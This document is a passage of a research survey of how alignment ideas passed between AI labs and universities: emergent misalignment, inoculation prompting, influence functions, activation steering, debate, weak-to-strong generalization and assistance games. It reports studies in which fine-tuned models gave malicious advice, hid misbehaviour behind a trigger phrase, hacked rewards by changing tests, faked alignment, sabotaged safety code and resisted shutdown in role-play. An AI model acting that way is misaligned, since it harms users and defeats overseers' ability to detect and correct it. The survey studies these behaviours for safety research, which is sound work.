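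Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight open-ended questions, many times each. In one, a user said she had had enough of her husband, and the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

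On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9%. This lower figure is a better guide to how often the model misbehaved, because the researchers had picked the eight questions themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less of the effect, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked for answers in the form of code. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, also became misaligned.

### What the controls ruled out

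To test whether fine-tuning on any code would damage the model, the researchers trained another copy on the same requests with secure answers. That copy showed no misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. To test whether insecure code had simply removed the model's safety training, they compared the model with a jailbroken one, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often than the jailbroken one, but gave more malicious answers to harmless questions.

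The most informative control kept the assistant's insecure code the same and changed only the user's request, so that the user now asked for insecure code for a teaching purpose, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on this data showed no misalignment, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Training on the original data plausibly favours an assistant that would slip a flaw into an unsuspecting user's program, whereas an assistant that gives a teacher a flawed example need not be malicious.

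Two further experiments made the finding more worrying. In one, the training data contained insecure code only after a trigger phrase. The model behaved normally unless the phrase appeared, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably miss the problem. In the other, training on lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, also produced malicious answers, which showed that the effect did not require code.

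Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results highly surprising. These ratings matter because explaining the results in terms of a malicious character can seem obvious in hindsight.

### An independent result with university co-authors

Evans and Betley worked at Truthful AI, which Evans started after leaving Oxford in 2022. Press coverage could easily leave the impression that emergent misalignment was a university finding. Fortune (2025), for example, introduced Evans as the leader of a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, where he has an affiliation.

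Of the paper's other six authors, one had no institution and the rest were at University College London, the Warsaw University of Technology, the University of Toronto, the Center on Long-Term Risk (a nonprofit) and the UK AI Security Institute. If the eight authors share credit equally, and Evans's share is split between Truthful AI and Berkeley, universities receive 3.5 shares, or 44%. Since the project came out of Truthful AI's research, it seems most accurate to call the finding an independent organisation's result with substantial university participation.

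None of the authors worked at a frontier lab, but they relied on fine-tuning access sold by OpenAI and adapted their data from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper led by Anthropic.

### OpenAI's explanation

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues published OpenAI's response, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They still found the effect when they repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o with newly generated answers and a stricter definition of misalignment. For example, a wish for more power no longer counted by itself.

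They then fine-tuned models on advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned, more so than training on insecure code did. When a user needed money, a model trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and correct answers caused none.

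All these wrong answers came from a model prompted to answer badly, so the fine-tuned model might have been copying that model's misalignment. The OpenAI team tested this with reinforcement learning, because a numerical reward contains far less information than a written answer. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model also became misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

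To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning:

1. They measured how much each of 2.1 million features had increased on the test questions, and kept 1,000 candidates.
2. They added each candidate's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether it reduced misalignment.
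3. They examined the ten features with the strongest effects by looking at the text that activated them most.

The strongest feature, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during initial training. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, since this makes the training answers more likely. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model becomes misaligned in general.

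The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when just 5% of the training data was bad, but the model gave no misaligned answers until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

The misalignment was surprisingly easy to repair. The team took a model misaligned by insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had suppressed the general misbehaviour without fully undoing the training on insecure code.

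Outsiders can pay to fine-tune GPT-4o, but they can't see its activations, and they could not have trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on part of its original training data. They also could not have used the versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini without safety training that OpenAI also tested. Three months earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made SAE research a lower priority. Wang and colleagues found that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but acknowledged that this was an easy case because they already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain.

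### The same effect in small open models

The same month, a group outside OpenAI reached a similar explanation using models anyone can download. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in the simplest possible setting. Two of those colleagues, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind, though Quanta Magazine credits the study to Imperial College London.

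The study used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and was coherent 99% of the time. The effect also appeared in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that it occurred in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A very small change to the weights was enough to cause it.

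That change was a rank-1 adapter. A weight matrix W normally turns an input x into Wx. With the adapter, the output becomes

output = Wx + (a · x) × b

where a and b are two learned lists of numbers. The product a · x is a single number that sets how strongly the adapter responds to the input, and b is the direction in which it changes the output. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights, while the adapter adds only 10,000 numbers. Whatever the input, the adapter can only push the output along one line, yet this was enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

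In a companion paper, Soligo and colleagues found a direction for misalignment by subtracting average activations, the simple method that had beaten SAEs at detecting concepts in the Stanford tests. Adding this direction to a normal model's activations made the model misaligned. Removing it from misaligned models improved their behaviour, even in models trained on different data. This suggests that researchers can find a direction that controls emergent misalignment without an SAE, although SAE features gave OpenAI a clearer idea of what such directions represent.

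### From a control experiment to inoculation prompting

The teaching-purpose control had shown that changing the request but not the answers could prevent emergent misalignment. In October 2025, two groups published this idea as a general technique. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model.

Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke worked on both the original experiment and *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), which came from University College London, the Center on Long-Term Risk, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, each time with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that instruction, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained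 in the usual way. The models trained with the instruction still wrote insecure code, so the technique limited how far the bad behaviour spread but did not remove it.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the training answers less surprising. Fine-tuning reduces a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer. In an invented, simplified case with two possible answers, a model writes the flawed version of a program 1% of the time. The loss is then 4.6, and the push towards the flawed version is proportional to 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. If an instruction to be malicious raises the probability to 60%, the loss falls to 0.51 and the push to 0.40. Because the instruction already produces much of the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

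Some of their experiments support this account. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not flaws had no protective effect. In another test, the team first trained a small model to answer in German when the prompt called it Alice. "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation against speaking German in general, but not on a model that had never learned the association. A similar test with capital letters gave a weaker result.

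Tan and colleagues also tested a model trained on the teaching-purpose control data by telling it that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class. It gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model gave none with the same prompt. The teaching context in the training data had apparently confined some of the misalignment to similar contexts instead of preventing it altogether.

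The second paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), has the same main title. Wichers, Ebtekar and their colleagues were mostly fellows in research programmes, working with advisers at Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. They credit Betley's team with showing that the idea prevents emergent misalignment, and they thank Tan for suggesting the name after the two groups discovered that they were testing the same thing. The groups had therefore worked separately, but from a common source.

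Wichers and colleagues used the technique against other unwanted behaviors. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model only on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts included an instruction to write such programs, the model learned to cheat less. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems correctly than before training.

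The researchers also documented several weaknesses. Developers have to know which behaviour they want to prevent, and small changes of wording can matter. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" helped against flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Two of the six models tested became more willing to follow instructions that requested the bad behaviour. In Anthropic's summary of the work, the researchers add that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

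### Anthropic's test in realistic training

Companies don't normally train models on insecure code or bad advice deliberately, but they do train them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A model can learn to cheat on these tasks, for example by changing the tests its program is supposed to pass. This is called reward hacking. In June, Wang and colleagues had found that their reward-hacking models gave no misaligned answers to the main test questions but were more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

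In August, Mia Taylor and colleagues, again including Betley and Evans, reported that fine-tuning a model on examples of fairly harmless cheating could produce broader misalignment. So outsiders had connected reward hacking to the original finding before Anthropic published its study.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether emergent misalignment could arise in a company's own training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in real training. As the model learned to cheat, it became more likely to cooperate with hackers and to pretend to be aligned. When asked to work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In one case, The Decoder reports, it deliberately built a weak tool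 for detecting misalignment.

After ordinary RLHF, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks. A company that tested it only in conversation could have concluded that the problem was gone.

Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, did better. It reduced misalignment by roughly 75–90%, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment*, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. This fits Tan's results, in which the narrow bad habit also survived. Inoculation is therefore no substitute for fixing the tasks, because a customer who wants working software will still object to a model that cheats on tests, however well it behaves otherwise.

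The misalignment was only partly "natural", as the paper's title calls it, because Anthropic's researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks that they knew were vulnerable. The experiment shows that real training tasks can produce emergent misalignment under these conditions, but not how often it arises in normal product development. Still, the experiment was much closer to normal development than fine-tuning on 6,000 insecure programs. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run it, because the company does not share its training tasks.

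IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic has confirmed using inoculation prompting in training Claude. This is adoption in the strict sense, but the evidence is Anthropic's own statement, and outsiders can't measure how much the technique affects Claude's behaviour. There is no comparable public evidence for the other frontier labs.

### Replications and doubts in 2026

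The original paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, seven months after OpenAI published its explanation of the effect. It had a new title, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

OpenAI's account has held up fairly well in outside tests. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn applied a similar SAE method to four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single feature could raise a normal model's misalignment rate to as much as 62%. The team then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, as OpenAI's account would predict.

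A feature that researchers find in an already misaligned model might be a side effect of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying the relevant directions before any fine-tuning, which makes it more plausible that they help cause the misalignment.

Other researchers questioned whether malicious data are necessary for emergent misalignment. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind such research, describes models fine-tuned on harmless but odd preferences. The researchers asked these models the eight original questions. They classified 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic tastes, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on a preference for scatological material. An earlier study with a different set-up had reported 4.0% for insecure code.

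Tan and colleagues had also found misalignment after training on unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect, so fine-tuning on preferences is not enough by itself to cause misalignment. The instruction to be a "malicious, evil assistant" reduced the effect here as well, which they take as a sign that the model somehow associates odd tastes with malice. That is possible, but it stretches the original explanation, which relied on the training answers being harmful to the user.

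The quick repair that OpenAI reported has also come into question. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. Much of this effect depended on differences in the length of the training answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. OpenAI's repair experiment is worth repeating with answers of matched length before anyone relies on it.

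Measurement is a problem throughout this research. Betley's team counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment, while Tan's team set the limit at 50, so their rates are not directly comparable. The choice of questions also affects the results. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied from question to question, and that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted its later scores. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zürich, compared eight open models and 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

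These objections mostly concern the size, cause and permanence of the effect. Too many groups have produced it in too many models for the basic finding to be a mistake. But a single percentage is a poor measure of how dangerous a given model is, and the 20% figure widely reported in 2025 came from eight questions and one model.

### Who led each stage

Truthful AI and its university co-authors were the first to describe and demonstrate emergent misalignment. They used GPT-4o, a commercial model, so labs did not need to scale the finding up. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then reproduced the effect in models small enough for most universities to study.

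OpenAI led in explaining how emergent misalignment works inside a commercial model, while researchers at Imperial College and Google DeepMind found a similar mechanism in open models. Anthropic led in testing the effect in realistic training. Researchers at universities and independent organisations developed inoculation prompting alongside a group with Anthropic advisers, and Anthropic is the only frontier lab known to have adopted it. Academics have done most of the outside testing since then. They can repeat the experiments on open models but can't check Anthropic's results on its own training tasks.

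## Are these four cases typical?

Learning from human feedback, direct preference optimization, sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment are well documented because they moved between organisations, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose universities publish 200 ideas and labs adopt 10 of them, while labs publish 20 ideas and universities adopt 10. Someone who studies only the 20 adopted ideas will see equal numbers moving in each direction, even though an idea from a lab was ten times as likely to be adopted.

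The proper way to correct for selection bias would be to follow a random sample of alignment papers from one year, say 2018. Five more ideas offer a rougher check. Influence functions and activation steering began outside the labs. Debate and weak-to-strong generalization began at OpenAI. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning came from Berkeley and largely stayed in universities. All five are still well known, so they correct only part of the bias.

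### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much each training example shaped a model's output. The direct way to find out is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare, but nobody can afford to do that for every example. Statisticians had a shortcut for small models by the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to neural networks at Stanford. The estimate is

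change in parameters after removing an example ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

Here n is the number of training examples, and g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss on that example changes as each parameter changes. H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average loss curves, and so how much changing the parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the data.

A one-parameter model that learns the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimising half the squared error settles on 3. For the example 6, g is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 would lower the parameter by 0.75, to 2.25. The true answer is 2, because the formula treats the removal as a tiny change, which is a better approximation when there are thousands of examples.

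On an image classifier with only 2,616 parameters, Koh and Liang's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened when they removed training examples and continued training. They also used the method to attack a larger classifier. They targeted 591 test images separately, each time changing a single training image in a way no person could see, and reversed the classifier's answer on 335 of them.

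Language models were too big for this, since H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues reached that size at Anthropic, when the previous record was 300 million parameters. They treated each layer separately and described each layer's curvature mainly with two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace one with a trillion.

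Grosse and colleagues looked for the training text that most influenced an assistant's refusal to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared phrases with the refusal, such as "continue existing". In a 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. The researchers concluded that such role-play comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. However, they searched only part of the training data, and they studied models before fine-tuning, although the refusal came from a fine-tuned model.

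The three researchers who led this work were also affiliated with the University of Toronto and its partner, the Vector Institute, and Grosse had co-written the 2015 paper on which the approximation is based. So academics who already knew how to scale the method brought it to Anthropic.

The method then moved back outside Anthropic. *Usable XAI* (2024) reimplemented it on open models with up to 13 billion parameters, and *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extended it to models trained in several stages, addressing a gap noted in the Anthropic paper.

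Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) at the IT University of Copenhagen ran the most careful outside test, *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. For patterns like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%. For facts, it was at most 35%, and many top-ranked sentences mentioned only part of the fact, for example Paris or France but not both.

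Facts were an awkward test because deleting the relevant sentences lowered the models' factual accuracy by less than four percentage points. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data. The method can suggest where a behaviour came from but cannot yet prove it. None of this work documents a lab using the method to train or check a released model.

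### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed the vector from just two prompts:

steered activation = activation + c × (activation for "Love" − activation for "Hate")

where c sets the strength. With a vector for weddings, the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned the subject rose from about 2% to over 90%. Conduct was harder to change than topic. Steering lowered the average toxicity score of a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 0.134 to 0.112 and made its text less fluent. For a Llama 3 model, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

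Most of the team were independent researchers or worked at nonprofits, though one was at the University of Bristol and another, Monte MacDiarmid, was at Anthropic. They credit earlier papers that found steering vectors by a slower search, and a similar method for truthfulness that Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard developed independently. Two months later, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) applied a wider set of techniques to honesty, power-seeking and other traits. Its contributors included researchers from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and several universities, so the idea can't be credited to a single kind of organisation.

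In 2025 Anthropic announced persona vectors. Lambert explains that the method starts from a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and automatically finds a direction for it by subtracting average activations. Soligo and colleagues found a direction for misalignment the same way. Developers can then monitor the trait, suppress it, or try to stop fine-tuning from strengthening it.

VentureBeat reports that the work came from the Anthropic Fellows Program. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* lists authors at UT Austin, Berkeley, Constellation and Truthful AI as well as Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the main tests used open models from Alibaba and Meta with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The technique got its publicity from Anthropic's name, but a well-equipped university group could have done the experiments.

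Anthropic has also used steering on its own models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers used steering to weaken sparse autoencoder features related to being tested and observed how the model behaved, according to a forum post by Hua. They ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Suppressing the model's awareness of testing increased deception slightly more than in earlier models, though Anthropic called the effect modest. These cases count as adoption for testing, but they don't show that customers use a steered Claude.

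Research in 2026 has raised doubts about how specific the vectors are. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) examines vectors made for pairs of rival ethical frameworks. In two of three models, both vectors in a pair moved the scores for both frameworks in the same direction or left them unchanged. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made persona vectors control sycophancy about as well as vectors designed for that purpose, which suggests that a vector's label is a poor guide to its other effects.

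Results also vary from prompt to prompt. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the best combination of vector and test on one open model had an average effect of 25.9, with a standard deviation of 32.0. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses the persona-vectors dataset to benchmark a new method, so the version that Anthropic publicised now shapes outside research.

### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. The hope is that a weak judge can supervise strong systems, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

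Suppose an answer rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, too many to check. In a debate, the opponent disputes one claim at each level, so the judge has to check only one claim at the bottom. Irving and colleagues made this precise with an analogy to complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time can verify an answer that comes with a short proof (the class NP). With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. PSPACE includes the question of whether a player can force a win in many board games.

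The experiment was modest. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, chosen by the debaters. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Academics took up the theory about eighteen months later, when *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled the conditions under which honesty wins. In the original proposal, the honest debater might need an impossibly long computation to defend a true answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules under which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater who can do exponentially more. All three were at Google DeepMind, where Irving had moved from OpenAI.

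The tests with realistic questions came later. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University had people debate questions about a story the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues, a team led from University College London with co-authors at Anthropic, used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

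That same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate also beat consultancy when weaker models did the judging. The comparison somewhat favours debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out in its summary of these three studies that the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, while a real assistant may be right far more often. DeepMind's results were mixed when debate was compared with a judge answering alone, except where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

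How well debate works now depends heavily on who judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one set-up raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger, which is the situation debate was designed for.

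Irving later moved again, to the UK AI Security Institute, which has become one of debate's main backers. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues there describe how a company might argue that an AI research agent trained by debate will not sabotage its work. The argument requires that the agent is good at debate, that being good at debate implies it is mostly honest, that it stays that way after release, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The second requirement looks the hardest to meet, since it fails if a debater can win by exploiting the judge. There is no public record of a frontier lab training a released model this way.

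### Weak-to-strong generalization

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked a related question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). If people one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, will the system learn the task they meant or copy their mistakes? To study this in advance, the team used a small model as the supervisor. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and measured

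performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On 22 language tasks, ordinary fine-tuning recovered about a quarter of the gap when the weakest supervisor was paired with the strongest student. This rose to nearly 80% with an added loss term that let the student keep its confident answers when they differed from the supervisor's. On the task closest to alignment practice, predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer, ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 10%.

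The paper describes the main weakness of its analogy. GPT-4 had learned from text in which people do these tasks well, so weak labels only had to bring out knowledge it already had. A future system may lack that knowledge for a task no human can do. Human errors may also be much easier for it to imitate than GPT-2's errors were for GPT-4, because its training text is full of human errors.

University researchers had long studied how to learn from cheap, unreliable labels, and Burns and colleagues cite that work, including Stanford's Snorkel system. OpenAI turned this old problem into one about supervising powerful AI. It also offered grants for research on the question, so the academic response wasn't entirely spontaneous.

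The response was large and, in part, theoretical. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared within six months. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends an earlier result which, under certain assumptions, has the form

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly does no better than the supervisor. This explains why OpenAI's extra term helped and why the same paper warns against training too long on weak labels.

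*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites studies of weak-to-strong generalization in image models, in reasoning, with misleading correlations and in combination with debate. OpenAI posed the question and universities took it up quickly, much as they had with RLHF. But RLHF was already in a product, whereas no lab has documented using weak-to-strong training for a released model.

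### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley defined this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They described alignment as a game between a person and a robot who receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goals. Only the person knows those goals, so the robot has to infer them from what the person does. Researchers now call these games assistance games.

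In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot can then make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignores the robot makes staples. The robot infers that staples are more valuable and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot understands this as a lesson, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02, but the pair gains about 4 overall. A good helper therefore needs to treat people as teachers, which standard methods of learning from demonstrations don't do.

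The idea's best-known consequence concerns the off switch. Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −12. Acting at once has an expected value of 1.2. If the robot waits and lets a person who knows the true value switch it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 6. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that the robot's uncertainty then gives it a reason to leave the switch alone. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that this result is fragile, because a robot whose programmers made a mistake in specifying the possible goals can be confidently wrong and will then ignore the switch.

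Nobody has published a fair comparison of the idea with RLHF on a large language model, so it hasn't been shown to be worse. It did have a severe practical problem. With ten possible goals and five human actions, solving the game meant comparing 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, rules for how the person might behave. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed that, because the person knows the goal, their best action can be chosen separately for each goal. That leaves 50 combinations of goal and action in this example. The change let the Berkeley team solve larger problems without losing the best solution, though these were still tiny compared with conversation.

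The argument that labs absorbed the idea in another form is weak. RLHF also infers goals from human behaviour, and theorists can describe it as a restricted kind of assistance game, but it developed from the preference-learning papers of 2011 and 2012. In RLHF, the model also optimises a fixed estimate of the reward, so it lacks the continuing uncertainty that distinguished the Berkeley proposal. Some researchers did move to labs, including Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the 2016 paper and went on to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Her influence there may be considerable, but no released model is documented as using assistance games.

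Nobody seems to have tried assistance games at scale, and their defenders agree. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley argue that RLHF discourages a model from asking what the user meant, because it rewards single answers that people rate highly. They also argue that RLHF gives a model a reason to deceive, because the reward depends on people's feedback and not on what they want. They say assistance games have been neglected because the games are hard to solve and because it is hard to get a realistic model of how people respond to an assistant.

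Laidlaw's team tackled both in Minecraft, where an assistant helped to build houses without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the user had in mind. The assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to finish. This is an advance on a grid of squares, but a house is much easier to specify than a person's wishes. The protection against deception is also limited by the accuracy of the model of the human.

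Other researchers are now applying the framework to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses it to decide when an assistant should ask a question before acting, with a language model playing the user. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) continues the theory. If labs take up the idea, it may well be in a reduced form, as a way for agents to know when to ask a question.

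### How the five compare

| Idea | First statement | Demonstration | Scaling | Adoption | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Statisticians, then Stanford | Stanford | Anthropic, with Toronto academics | None documented | Universities, including Copenhagen |
| Activation steering | Universities and independent researchers | Independent researchers, Harvard, Center for AI Safety | Anthropic | Anthropic, in testing before release | Universities, including Stanford |
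| Debate | OpenAI | OpenAI, on digits | UCL and Google DeepMind | None documented | NYU, UCL and Google DeepMind |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | None documented | Universities |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Berkeley | Berkeley | Berkeley, in Minecraft only | None documented | Little |

The five resemble the main cases. Leadership usually changes from stage to stage, labs did most of the work on the largest models, and universities did much of the outside testing. People also carried ideas between organisations here, as Irving and Grosse did, in ways that a list of citations would not show.

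Each of the four main cases led to something that a lab has used in training or testing a released model, but only one of these five did. Anyone who knew only the famous cases would greatly overestimate how often good ideas reach products.

An academic origin doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI's two ideas got no further than Berkeley's. A better explanation is that RLHF and DPO solved problems that labs already had, and that researchers can try steering in an afternoon. Debate and weak-to-strong generalization are meant for systems that people can no longer check, a problem that seemed remote when OpenAI proposed them. If that explanation is right, labs should begin to adopt one or both as their models' work becomes too hard for people to judge. If they don't, the more likely reason is that the methods don't work well enough.

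## What do citation and text counts show?

Nine cases are too few to show how alignment ideas usually move, and all nine are well known. Researchers who count phrases, citations and funding statements can cover tens of thousands of papers, including obscure ones. They have mostly found that papers from large technology companies attract more attention per paper than those from universities. But attention doesn't reliably show which way an idea moved, because a paper can attract it by introducing an idea, making someone else's idea work, or giving an old idea a memorable name.

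### Following a phrase from paper to paper

Giziński and colleagues used phrases as rough stand-ins for ideas. When a paper's abstract contains the same phrase as the abstract of something it cites, the later authors may have picked up the idea from the earlier ones. To find the phrases that spread best in this way, which they call memes, the researchers used a score that Kuhn, Perc and Helbing proposed in 2014:

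meme score = frequency × sticking factor ÷ sparking factor

Frequency is the share of all papers that contain the phrase. The sticking factor is the share that contain it among papers that cite at least one paper containing it. The sparking factor is the same share among papers that cite no paper containing it. Dividing by the sparking factor lowers the score of ordinary expressions that authors use without copying them from anyone.

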